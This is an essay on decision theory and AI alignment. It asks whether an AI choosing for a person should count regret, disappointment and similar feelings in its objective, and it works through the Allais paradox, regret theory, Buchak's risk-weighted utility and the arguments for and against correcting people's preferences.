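# Leaving regret and other emotions out of an AI's objectives: paternalism or correction of preferences?

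## How an AI's objective can override a wish to avoid regret

An AI system choosing for someone between a sure million dollars and a slightly risky gamble can reach a different answer depending on whether it takes the person's regret into account. Suppose the gamble pays a million dollars with 89% probability, five million with 10%, and nothing with 1%. Many people would turn it down because they imagine winning nothing and knowing for years afterwards that they could have had a million dollars. Felt regret is the painful feeling that one would have done better by choosing otherwise. Anticipated regret is a forecast of that feeling before choosing, and regret aversion is a willingness to give up expected gain to avoid it.

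An AI that chooses on someone's behalf needs an objective, which is a ranking or score for comparing the results of its possible actions. The objective can count only the features of a result that the designers include in a list called the outcome description. If money is the only feature listed, losing the gamble and never having been offered anything count as the same result, zero dollars. With ordinary amounts and odds, this AI takes the gamble for a person who would have refused it.

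### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when results are uncertain. It assigns each possible result a number, called its utility, that represents how much the person wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. On this theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms chooses as if they were calculating this sum. Two of the axioms require that a person can compare any two gambles and that, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A third, continuity, rules out treating any result as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. The fourth is the independence axiom,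 which a wish to avoid regret can lead people to violate.

Under the independence axiom, a part shared by two gambles should not affect which of them a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines it this way: if a person likes B at least as much as A, then for any third thing C (the shared part) and any probability *p*, they must also like "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C". Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is a similar rule for cases where nobody has supplied the probabilities. It requires a person to ignore any state of the world in which the two options give the same result.

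In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles that lead many people to break the axiom, even though it is hard to object to when stated this way. The gambles can be pictured as drawing one ticket from a drum of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| 1B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 2A | $1M | $1M | nothing |
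| 2B | nothing | $5M | nothing |

The person brought the AI the choice between 1A and 1B. The other choice is between an 11% chance of $1M (2A) and a 10% chance of $5M (2B). Most people choose 1A and 2B. In the first choice, even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing presumably looks foolish when they could take a million dollars. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, and 10% and 11% feel much the same, so they go for the larger prize.

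But 1A and 2A differ only in the last column, which shows what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and so do 1B and 2B. Those tickets pay the same under 1A as under 1B, and the same under 2A as under 2B, so someone who obeys the independence axiom takes both As or both Bs. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits the popular pattern of 1A and 2B, because preferring 1A requires 0.11 × *u*($1M) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5M) + 0.01 × *u*(nothing), and preferring 2B requires the reverse.

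AI researchers have built a good deal on this theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a dominant practice that treats human preferences as a utility or reward function and judges AI systems by how well they maximize expected utility. Under this practice, a system counts as aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can. This leaves open what the utility function should cover. A designer could apply it to bank balances alone, or to bank balances together with how the person feels about them.

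### The example in numbers

Give nothing a utility of 0, $1M a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of 1.3. The 0 and the 1 only fix the scale, much as freezing and boiling points do on a thermometer. The 1.3 carries the information: the four extra millions together add three tenths as much as the first million did. An AI that counts only money then gets these scores:

- 1A: 1.00
- 1B: 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.02

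So the AI gambles. The margin is thin, but the AI picks the top score however thin the margin.

If a regret penalty of 10 applies only to drawing ticket 1 after declining the sure million, the utility of that result falls from 0 to −10. The score of 1B falls to 1.02 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.92, below the sure million's score of 1, so the AI takes the sure million. Ticket 1 has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn, so each unit of regret lowers the score of 1B by 0.01. Without the penalty, 1B led by 0.02, so any penalty above 2 reverses the choice.

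The threshold of 2 is twice the difference in utility between nothing and a million dollars, so the person would have to find the regret twice as bad as lacking the money. That seems high, but the threshold depends heavily on the utility of $5M, set here at 1.3. If that utility is *v*, the regret cost has to exceed 10*v* − 11. At *v* = 1.15 a cost above 0.5 is enough, and the threshold falls to zero as *v* comes down to 1.1. The regret cost of 10 was chosen to make the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of how much people suffer.

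In the second pair, 2A scores 0.11 and 2B scores 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13. The AI chooses 2B if we assume that someone who loses 2B feels no regret, because they never gave up a sure thing and would probably have got nothing from 2A either.

| | Money only | Regret cost of 10 for losing after declining the sure million |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.13 |

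With regret on the list, then, the AI makes both of the popular choices, and it makes them by maximizing expected utility.

### Narrow and rich descriptions

The two columns of scores differ only in how outcomes are described. The narrow description leaves out the person's feelings and the options they passed up, while the rich one includes regret or similar feelings. Under the narrow description, ticket 1 gives nothing in both 1B and 2B. Under the rich one, it gives "nothing, with regret at having turned down a sure million" in 1B and plain "nothing" in 2B. With the last column covered, the rows no longer match, so the independence axiom no longer links the two choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same repair to a version of the paradox with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, adding a term to the one losing result that follows a refusal of certain money.

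The same repair would work for any violation of any axiom. One could find a difference between the two situations and write it into the results, and the inconsistency would disappear. But a theory that no choice could violate would be useless as a standard of rationality. Some decision theorists therefore restrict what may go into a description, for instance to differences that a person could reasonably care about. Others accept the consequence and treat expected utility as a way of organizing a person's beliefs and desires, not as a test of rationality. An AI designer cannot stay neutral between these responses for long, because somebody has to list what the descriptions may include, and that means deciding whether regret is a real part of what happens to the person.

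An AI that describes results narrowly, as money alone, cannot get around this by learning from the person's behaviour. Many systems that learn preferences from choices use what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a noisily rational model: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. On the narrow description, the gap in expected utility between 1B and 1A always equals the gap between 2B and 2A, whatever utilities the system tries. The model must therefore predict 1B exactly as often as 2B. Suppose someone faces both choices equally often and always takes 1A in the first and 2B in the second. The model fits this behaviour best by setting the probabilities of 1B and 2B at one half, which treats the person's consistent choices as random.

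### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately the decision analyst David Bell, published formal theories of choice that include regret in the description of an outcome. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell (1982) suggested that expected utility appears to fail because describing outcomes only in money leaves something out. A person who learns that the other option would have been better may feel a loss on top of the financial one, and may give up money to avoid that feeling. Bell thought that adding regret would help the theory predict behaviour. He also thought it might make the theory a more convincing guide to how people should choose, which is the point in dispute over AI objectives.

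The core of the theory fits in one formula. If a person gets *x* and would have got *y* from the option they turned down, the value of that result to them is

*u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)).

The first term is the utility of what they got. The function *R* adjusts it for the difference from what they would have got. *R* is zero when the two are equal and negative when *x* is worse, to represent regret. When *x* is better, *R* can be positive, to represent the pleasure of having chosen well. One then averages over the tickets as before. The running example sets *R*(−1) to −10 and ignores the pleasure.

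A later paper, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (Bell, 1983), separated two components of risk aversion: decreasing marginal value, meaning that each further dollar is worth less than the one before, and regret aversion. In the example, 1B is worth $1.39 million on average, well ahead of the sure million. Decreasing marginal value puts the utility of $5M at 1.3 instead of 5, which shrinks that advantage to 0.02. Regret aversion then outweighs what remains. An AI with a narrow description can fully respect decreasing marginal value, because the utilities of money already include it, and still override regret aversion.

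The formula values an option only by comparison with an alternative, and these comparisons can run in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences may pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with what they started with. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, proved that exactly one family of regret functions avoids such circles for gambles settled by independent draws. A designer who wants an AI to count regret across many options therefore has fewer formulas to choose from than the two-option case suggests.

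### What the person finds out

To regret a choice, a person has to know that another option would have turned out better. Someone who takes 1B and gets nothing already knows this, because the alternative was a certain million. They may still feel regret if an AI makes the choice for them, since they could have taken the million without asking it.

By contrast, if a person takes 1A and no ticket is drawn, or nobody tells them which one was, they never learn whether they missed five million dollars. The score of 1.00 for the sure million depends on their not finding out. Bell's 1983 paper discusses such cases, in which people never learn the result of the option they rejected.

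Suppose instead that the person sees the ticket whatever they choose. Now 1A carries a 10% chance of learning that they could have had $5M, a shortfall of 0.3. Write *k* for the regret this causes. The score of 1A becomes 1 − 0.10*k*, which beats the gamble's 0.92 only if *k* is below 0.8. If regret is proportional to the shortfall, *k* is 3, 1A drops to 0.70, and the regret-averse person ought to gamble. When both results are revealed, proportional regret can never reverse an expected-utility ranking and only widens the gap, here from 0.02 to 0.22.

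So regret has to grow faster than the shortfall. If it grows with the square, *k* is 0.9 and the gamble still scores slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.91. If it grows with the cube, *k* is 0.27 and the sure million scores higher. For separate draws, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan derive a general condition that regret must meet to produce the Allais pattern. The person must give the gap between $5M and nothing more weight than the sum of the weights they give to the two smaller gaps, from $5M to $1M and from $1M to nothing. Even then, the pattern depends on circumstances such as starting wealth. In one case they work through, with logarithmic utility, people who start with more than about $21,000 take both gambles.

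The assumption that 2B brings no regret needs the same scrutiny. If separate drums settle 2A and 2B, a person who loses 2B does not know what 2A would have paid, and the odds are 89% that it would have paid nothing. But if one ticket settles both, as in the table, and the person sees that it was ticket 1, they can infer that 2A would have paid a million dollars. Their loss then looks exactly like the loss in 1B. Subtracting the same 10 for regret in that case lowers the value of 2B from 0.13 to 0.03, below the 0.11 of 2A (leaving aside any regret that 2A itself might bring). The AI then chooses 1A and 2A, which no longer fits the Allais pattern.

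According to Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, more people choose consistently with expected utility when the experimenter lays out the gambles column by column, which makes the shared part easy to see. They infer that these people were not choosing by regret, because their regret formula gives the same answer for both layouts. The inference is sound if the subjects thought of the two gambles as separate draws. But if they read each column as the same ticket in both gambles, which is a natural way to read such a table, regret theory also predicts the consistency they showed.

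Experiments that measure regret directly are more informative. In *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) estimated separate premiums for regret and the resolution of uncertainty, and found that what subjects learn affects their attitudes to both risk and regret. Subjects were mainly averse to regret, but they did not show the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence that people are averse to regret, but weaker evidence that regret theory's formula describes how they choose. A designer could accept that people are averse to regret without building the formula into an AI.

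### The dispute

The AI with the narrow description takes 1B for the person who asked for help. On 99 tickets out of 100, the person ends up with at least the million they would have had anyway, and on ten of those they get five million. On the remaining ticket they get nothing and feel the regret they would have paid to avoid. The AI may have disrespected them by overriding something they cared about, or it may have defensibly corrected a preference that was costing them money.

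Some would count regret in an AI's objective because the pain is a real harm to the person, and an objective that omits it misrepresents what they want. Others would leave it out as a correction, arguing that a well-informed and clear-headed person would not let regret decide the matter. Experiments can partly settle whether people stand by their regret aversion on reflection. Some would leave regret out for safety, whatever its merits, because an AI that scores higher when people feel less regret has an incentive to manage their feelings. Others would let the person decide, before the AI chooses anything, whether their regret should count.

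## The case for counting regret as part of what a person wants

The simplest argument for counting regret is that it hurts the person who draws ticket 1. We would think badly of a medical AI that compared operations by survival rate and ignored how much each one hurts. A financial AI that ignores regret also ignores pain, though usually milder pain.

Regret counts under the main accounts of well-being. On a pleasure-based account, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and regret hurts. On a desire-based account, a life goes better the more the person gets what they want, and most people want to be free of regret. How much regret counts can still differ between the two, because the first measures it by the pain the person would actually feel, which may be less than they fear, and the second by how strongly they want to avoid it. A designer could therefore agree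 that regret counts and still value it at less than the 2 units that would reverse the choice in the running example.

### Whether it is irrational to avoid regret

Loomes and Sugden thought that people who feel regret are not irrational to take it into account, provided they do so consistently. Such people will feel regret whether or not they approve of it, so anyone who ignored it would be wrong about what will happen to them.

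The dispute that followed, which Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker reviewed in 2015, is partly about the circular preferences that regret can produce. In one example, a person compares three options, and a single draw from three tickets determines the prize each option gives, measured in units of utility.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

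Each option gives an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so they all have the same expected utility. But someone whose regret grows faster than the shortfall prefers A to B, because B falls two short of A on ticket 3, while A never falls more than one short of B. For the same reason, they prefer B to C and C to A.

A defender of regret can answer that the circle appears only when the description of each option leaves out what the person declined. "A, having turned down B" brings less regret than "A, having turned down C". Including the declined option gives the person six things to rank instead of three, and they can rank these consistently, without a circle. They can still lose money on a series of swaps if they accept each offer without looking ahead, so an AI acting for them should keep track of the whole series. That risk is no reason to ignore regret in a single choice between 1A and 1B, because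 two options can't form a circle.

### Two ways of ending up with nothing

Adding regret to the description of outcomes can reconcile the Allais choices with the independence axiom, an idea that *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) traces to Howard Raiffa in 1968. This works only if the designer is entitled to treat getting nothing after declining a sure million as a different outcome from getting nothing after a long shot.

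In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes are different if and only if they "differ in a way that makes it rational to have a preference between them" (quoted in Wolfgang Schwarz, *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*). The two ways of getting nothing leave the same bank balance, but one hurts more, and it is rational to prefer less pain, so they are different outcomes by Broome's rule.

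People can have good reason to avoid a feeling even if it is unreasonable. Someone with a groundless fear of flying may sensibly pay more for the train, because the flight would be miserable however safe it is. Regret over losing a good gamble may also be unreasonable, since the person made no mistake in taking it, but it is still unpleasant, so it counts under Broome's rule. It is less clear that the rule helps a person who would feel nothing and simply dislikes having turned down a sure thing, since someone would first have to show that this is worth caring about.

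### Whether any choice could now count as consistent

The philosopher Lara Buchak and, separately, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin have complained that unlimited redescription makes expected utility theory trivial.

Broome's rule is a reply to this complaint because it disallows some redescriptions. Suppose someone takes 1A when the offer comes on a Tuesday and 1B when the same offer comes on a Wednesday. One could try to make these choices consistent by listing "a million dollars, on a Tuesday" as a separate outcome. Broome's rule allows this only if the day makes some difference to the person that is worth caring about. Otherwise, a million dollars is the same outcome on both days, and the choices are still inconsistent. But somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about before the theory can be used to test anyone's choices.

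Schwarz objects to Broome's rule by imagining an agent who prefers *x* to *y* although rationality requires indifference between them. She chooses *x* whenever she can and would pay to get it. Under the rule, her utility function cannot distinguish *x* from *y*, so she violates expected utility theory by acting on her preference. Schwarz would say that she acts exactly as she should given what she wants, but that her preference is irrational. He therefore puts no substantive limits on how outcomes can be redescribed. He accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

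Schwarz's way of dividing things up makes an AI designer's decisions more open. If a designer who thinks regret aversion foolish leaves it off the list of what a person wants, the AI cannot represent what it is overriding. If the designer lists it but gives it no weight, other people can at least see and dispute that decision. But Schwarz himself says that the unlimited version of his approach makes no predictions about behaviour, and an AI that has to act for someone needs some.

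Whether a person feels regret is a matter of fact that does not depend on their Allais choices, which is the better answer to the charge of triviality. They can report their regret, and it should vary with what they find out about the option they rejected. The charge is fair if a designer adds regret only because a customer's choices look inconsistent without it, but not if the customer says that they would lie awake over the lost million.

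### Preferences that no choice can show

A different difficulty arises if the description of an outcome includes the option the person declined. Expected utility theory requires people to have preferences between any two gambles, including gambles that no one could offer them. For example, it requires a preference between "nothing, after declining a sure million" and "nothing, with no sure million on offer". Nobody can ever face that choice, because the first outcome requires the sure million to be available and the second requires it not to be. Letting the person decide a day earlier whether the million will be offered doesn't help, because choosing not to have it offered would just be refusing it a day earlier.

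An AI that learns only from choices cannot observe this preference directly, so it has to ask about it or use a formula to infer it from other choices. How serious this problem is depends on how tightly the formula ties the unseen preferences to the ones that people can show. Buchak and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew have debated this in a more extreme case, where the description of every outcome includes the option that produced it.

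Their argument starts from Buchak's own theory of risk. Some people would choose the sure million even where they could feel no regret, for instance when setting up a trust that pays their heirs after their death. Buchak thinks such people may simply care more about the worse results of a gamble than about the better ones, and that this is rational. Her theory, which Pettigrew lays out in *Buchak on risk and rationality*, starts with the utility of an option's worst result and then adds each step up to a better one. In ordinary expected utility, one multiplies each step by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first passes that probability through a risk function *r*, which reflects the person's attitude to risk. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², good results that are merely possible count for less. The running example then gives these scores, without any regret:

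- 1A: 1
- 1B: 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.3 = 0.983
- 2A: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 2B: 0.10² × 1.3 = 0.0130

These scores yield the popular choices of 1A and 2B. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), Pettigrew accepts the preferences that Buchak's theory permits but rejects her way of calculating them. He thinks the value a person puts on an option should be their estimate of how well it will turn out, and that ordinary expected utility gives better estimates. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates his point with a fair coin, a bet on heads and a bet on tails that each pay 100, and a safe option worth 50. Someone who squares probabilities values each bet at 25. Their squared errors add up to 6,250 however the coin lands, compared with 5,000 for someone who values each bet at 50. Buchak replies that this shows only that the person's estimates are worse, not that they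 will ever pick an option that does worse however the coin lands.

Pettigrew keeps both the preferences and expected utility by assigning utility to pairs, each made up of a prize and the option that produced it. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out this method and his replies to two of Buchak's objections. Her first objection is that a pair such as "$5M from 1B" belongs to only one option, so we can learn almost nothing about its utility from the person's other choices. One could assign nearly any utilities to the pairs, and any probabilities, and still reproduce the same preferences. Pettigrew replies by setting the utility of each pair equal to the utility of getting the same prize for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the risk function and the prize's rank in the gamble. With that restriction, a person's preferences determine their probabilities completely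 and their utilities up to a choice of scale.

Buchak also objects that utility should attach to a person's ends, and that a pair mixes the end with the means. Pettigrew borrows a case from Bernard Williams to show that people reasonably care about such mixtures. Someone may think it worse to kill a prisoner themselves than to let a firing squad do it, although the prisoner dies either way. The example is persuasive for killing, but it is harder to see why anyone should care in the same way about which lottery their money came from. Pettigrew replies that he sees no reason to treat moral and non-moral cases differently.

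Buchak concedes that the restriction solves the problem of undetermined utilities, which she had doubted anyone could do consistently. She now objects that the resulting utilities correspond to nothing in the person's mind, and the running example supports her. In 1B, Pettigrew's factors are 1.99 for winning nothing, 1.09 for $1M and 0.10 for $5M. Winning $5M from 1B therefore has a utility of 0.13, far below the 1.09 for $1M. Adding 10 to all three original utilities only moves the zero of the scale and changes no preference. Yet winning nothing from 1B then has a utility of 19.9, compared with 11.99 for $1M and 1.13 for $5M, which ranks the prizes from worst to best in a way that nobody does.

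After this exchange, the case for regret is stronger than the case for Pettigrew's pairs. Regret lowers the value of a single result that the person does find worse, and that result remains worse wherever one puts the zero. Regret theory's formula also restricts what the unobserved preferences can be. But experiments give the formula only weak support, so an AI that used it to fill in those preferences could get them wrong and would do better to ask the person.

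### What happens when the description is complete

Listing everything a person cares about also causes trouble for Buchak's alternative. Someone who takes the sure million may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or have good luck unrelated to the prize. Expected utility theory can lump such possibilities together, because replacing several results with their average leaves the total unchanged. Mogensen, citing 2017 work by Thoma and Weisberg, notes that Buchak's theory cannot do this. Lumping changes which result is the worst and how likely it is, which changes the score.

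A small calculation shows what is at stake in the Allais choices. Suppose that, whatever the person wins, a separate toss of fortune's coin either adds 1 to their utility or takes 1 away. With probabilities squared as before, the scores become:

| | Prizes alone | Prizes and the luck of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1B | 0.983 | 0.502 |
| 2A | 0.012 | −0.439 |
| 2B | 0.013 | −0.429 |

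The person now takes both gambles, so the Allais pattern disappears. The amount of luck is invented, and a different amount or risk function could bring the pattern back. But the calculation does show that Buchak's explanation of the pattern can depend on leaving out the rest of the person's life.

Regret holds up better as an explanation here. Someone who turned down a sure million knows they did so, whatever else happens to them. If luck leaves their regret unchanged and adds as much as it subtracts, it averages out, and the scores stay at 1.00 for 1A and 0.92 for 1B.

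### Disappointment, anxiety and thrill

If regret belongs in the outcome description because people feel it, other feelings arguably belong there too. Disappointment, the closest to regret, comes from comparing a result with what the same option might have paid, while regret comes from comparing it with what another option would have paid. Losing on option 1B is very disappointing because a million was almost certain, while losing on option 2B is hardly disappointing.

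Disappointment can produce the Allais pattern without regret. Suppose that a person's disappointment is proportional to how far their result falls short of the option's expected utility, and ignore any pleasure at doing better than expected. If each unit of shortfall lowers their utility by between about 0.71 and 1.05 units, they will choose 1A and 2B. An AI therefore cannot tell from the popular choices which of the two feelings a person wants to avoid. This matters in practice because concealing what the rejected option would have paid can reduce regret but not disappointment. Disappointment also does not depend on which other options were available, so it avoids the problem of preferences that no choice can show.

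Unlike regret, anxiety comes before the draw. Someone waiting on 1B is anxious whichever ticket comes up, whereas regret follows only from ticket 1. Anxiety therefore needs to lower the person's utility by only a little over 0.02 to make the sure million the better choice, a hundredth of the regret needed. But an AI can often remove the anxiety by arranging a quick draw or by not mentioning the gamble until it is over. That may be kind, or it may be concealment the person would resent.

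Unlike regret, the thrill of gambling is a reason to take risks. People who buy a lottery ticket get a few days of pleasant hope along with a poor bet, and an AI that counts only money would never buy them one. A designer who counts regret because it is a real feeling must either explain why thrill should not count or accept that the AI will sometimes gamble for fun. Addiction, for example, may justify excluding thrill in some cases, but a general preference for caution does not. People also have to take part to feel the thrill, so a bet that the AI places without telling anyone produces none.

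### Respecting other people's attitudes to risk

Buchak has also proposed a principle for choosing on behalf of others that doesn't require sorting out these feelings. According to Mogensen, the principle is to use the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to assume they are as wary of risk as a reasonable person could be. Buchak puts the limit of reasonable wariness near the point where someone cares five times as much about the worse half of the results as about the better half.

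Buchak's example is an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain in a pulled muscle and moderate pain in a spasm. She thinks anyone who does not know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. By the same reasoning, an AI that knows its user would refuse 1B should take the sure million. It does not have to find out whether the refusal comes from regret, disappointment or simply a dislike of risk.

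A designer who follows this principle must avoid counting the same reluctance twice. Giving regret a penalty of 10 and also squaring the probabilities lowers the score of 1B to 0.78, well below what either adjustment gives alone. If the person's wariness of risk is just their fear of regret, the designer should drop one of the two adjustments.

Buchak extends the principle to decisions that affect future generations, such as climate policy. Mogensen doubts that it applies to them. He argues that the value of a gamble to a person is undefined if that person might never exist, because someone who does not exist has no level of welfare. An AI acting for a living client can set that problem aside.

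Mogensen's doubts about groups are harder for an AI to avoid. He describes two people who each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would raise one of them to 11 and reduce the other to 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, but if both people square their probabilities, each values the toss at only 2.75 and wants to refuse it. Respecting each person's attitude to risk therefore means choosing what is certain to be worse in total. Mogensen concludes that such deference fits a morality based on justifying one's choices to each individual, but not the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. He adds, citing Johanna Thoma (who also criticizes corrected preferences), that someone who holds that view has no obvious reason to defer to attitudes that are not about outcomes.

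Regret gives such a person a reason, because it is part of the outcome. If an AI chooses for 10,000 people, each with a separate draw, and takes 1A for all of them, their total utility is 10,000. If it takes 1B for all of them and counts only money, the total is almost certain to be close to 10,200, with about 100 people left with nothing. If regret lowers the utility of each of those 100 people by 10, the expected total falls to 9,200, and even a designer who cares only about outcomes should have the AI take the sure million for everyone.

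## The case for correcting preferences before acting on them

Someone who acts for another person does not have to follow every wish as stated. If a client orders shares in a company that went bankrupt that morning, a good broker calls the client before buying them. Laundering preferences means removing or correcting some of a person's preferences before acting on the rest. Supporters of leaving regret out of an AI's objective can argue that regret aversion is also a mistake, and that the AI serves the person better by ignoring it. Whether they are right depends on what makes a preference mistaken and what should replace it.

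### Harsanyi's true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) defended a utilitarianism that measures how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. He held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he thought it absurd that we should have as much duty to help people satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. He therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which show in what a person does, from true preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Manifest preferences can come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion at the moment of choosing, and Harsanyi would count only true preferences.

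Someone who refuses 1B in a panic at the thought of losing a million dollars may well fail this test. But someone who calmly expects to be miserable for years after drawing ticket 1 need not fail it, because the misery would come too late to distort the choice, and they are treating it as one of the facts.

Harsanyi also assumed that rational preferences obey the sure-thing principle. That rules out the popular Allais choices only if losing 1B and losing 2B are the same result, which is the point in dispute. His treatment of gambling can accommodate the regretful person. He imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but at those odds winning it must matter to Mr X at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because he needs the deposit on a car. By the same method, if the utilities of the money are 0, 1 and 1.3,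 refusing 1B means that losing it would be more than 2 units worse than having nothing. The next step is to look for an explanation in the person's life, and years of regret would be one.

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He thought that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. Regret resembles envy in that both come from comparing what one has with something better. But unlike an envious person, someone who refuses 1B wishes nobody ill.

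### Goodin's filters

In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2010) distinguishes two ways for governments to filter preferences. Output filters, such as constitutional rights, rule out certain decisions however many people want them. Input filters exclude certain preferences from the count. For an AI, a narrow outcome description is an input filter, while a ban on staking more than a tenth of a client's savings would be an output filter. Goodin prefers input filters because a state that weighs a racist's wish to humiliate his neighbours insults them, even if their rights prevail. This reason for filtering does not apply to regret, because counting someone's regret insults nobody.

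Goodin finds five grounds for correcting people's preferences, all based on preferences those people already have. Two of them protect other people. Citizens may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same, and a government that counts preferences out of human sympathy has no duty to help a sadist. Neither ground applies to a refusal that harms no one. The other three can apply even to a person alone on an island. Their choices may not reflect what they prefer, they may wish they did not have a certain preference, or the preference may conflict with others that matter more to them.

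### Applying the grounds to regret

False beliefs are the easiest to deal with. Suppose the person expects regret to lower their utility by 10, but they would get over the loss within weeks and it would lower their utility by only 1.5. With the true figure, 1B scores 1.02 − 0.015 = 1.005, just ahead of the sure million, so an AI that knows this has good reason to gamble. It reaches that decision by counting regret accurately, and an objective that left regret out would make the wrong choice in other cases. If $5M had a utility of 1.15 instead of 1.3, the same regret of 1.5 would lower 1B's score from 1.005 to 0.99, and the AI ought to take the million.

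Goodin also thinks that ignoring a preference can respect a person who wishes they were free of it, such as a smoker who keeps trying to give up. Someone might likewise wish they could take a good bet without dreading the result. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell the smoker cigarettes brings them a little closer to being the person they want to be, but taking 1B for a regretful person does not make them any less regretful. If ticket 1 comes up, they have no money and still have the feeling they wanted to lose.

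To discuss clashes between preferences, Goodin borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who knows the risks of the road but still will not fasten his seat belt. Dworkin thinks it safe to predict that the refusal is inconsistent somewhere with the driver's own plans and commitments, and Goodin would give priority to the deeper preference. It is fairly clear which preference is deeper in the seat belt case, but not in the Allais choices. Someone who describes results by money alone must change one of the two choices, but the independence axiom allows choosing the safer option both times just as readily as the gamble both times. Lowering the utility of $5M from 1.3 to 1.05 makes the AI choose the safer option both times, with expected utilities of 1.00 to 0.995 and 0.110 to 0.105. A designer who corrects the person towards gambling is therefore relying on some view of what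 they really care about, which cannot be inferred from the inconsistency alone.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that people are reasonably good at stating rational axioms and rather bad at following them, so designers should align AI systems with explicit axioms instead of observed behaviour. Savage himself changed his Allais choices to fit his principle. But an axiom about gambles doesn't settle whether winning nothing and regretting it is a different outcome from just winning nothing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the preferences underneath. Their criticism also applies to attempts to correct risky choices with prospect theory, a psychological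 account of how people weigh gains, losses and odds.

Goodin tries to soften the paternalism of his proposal by noting that officials would only disregard certain votes, not force anyone to do anything. That difference matters when there are millions of votes, but when an AI acts for a single client, disregarding the client's only objection to 1B amounts to choosing 1B for them. Harsanyi put a value on free choice, and held that a less good option is still permissible if its utility plus that value at least matches the best option's utility. He meant this to leave people some moral freedom in how they spend their time, but it applies here too. The gamble leads by only 0.02, so a client would not have to value their freedom very highly for the other option to be permissible.

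Goodin also expects people to end up grateful to officials who corrected their mistakes, and he would let voters judge afterwards. Among 100 clients with separate draws, an AI that takes 1B will on average delight ten, make no difference to 89 and ruin one. Counting the grateful clients against the ruined one would favour the gamble, however terrible that one client's loss was.

### What an informed self would want

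A more ambitious approach than filtering out individual preferences is to replace them all with the person's idealized preferences, meaning what they would want if they were informed, clear-headed and reflective. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) groups the theories of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts of a person's good.

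Before any such adviser can judge 1B, we have to decide how much the adviser knows. An adviser who knew which ticket would be drawn would recommend the gamble on tickets 2 to 11, the sure million on ticket 1, and either option on the rest. That advice would have nothing to do with attitudes to risk, because the adviser would face none. So the adviser, as the person's informed self, must know the odds and how the person would feel on every ticket, but not which ticket will be drawn.

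Sidgwick considered, but did not finally adopt, the idea that a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast would include regret, because the person would feel in advance what it is like to draw ticket 1 after declining a million, as well as what it is like to win five million. This test removes exaggerated fears but gives full weight to the regret the person would actually feel.

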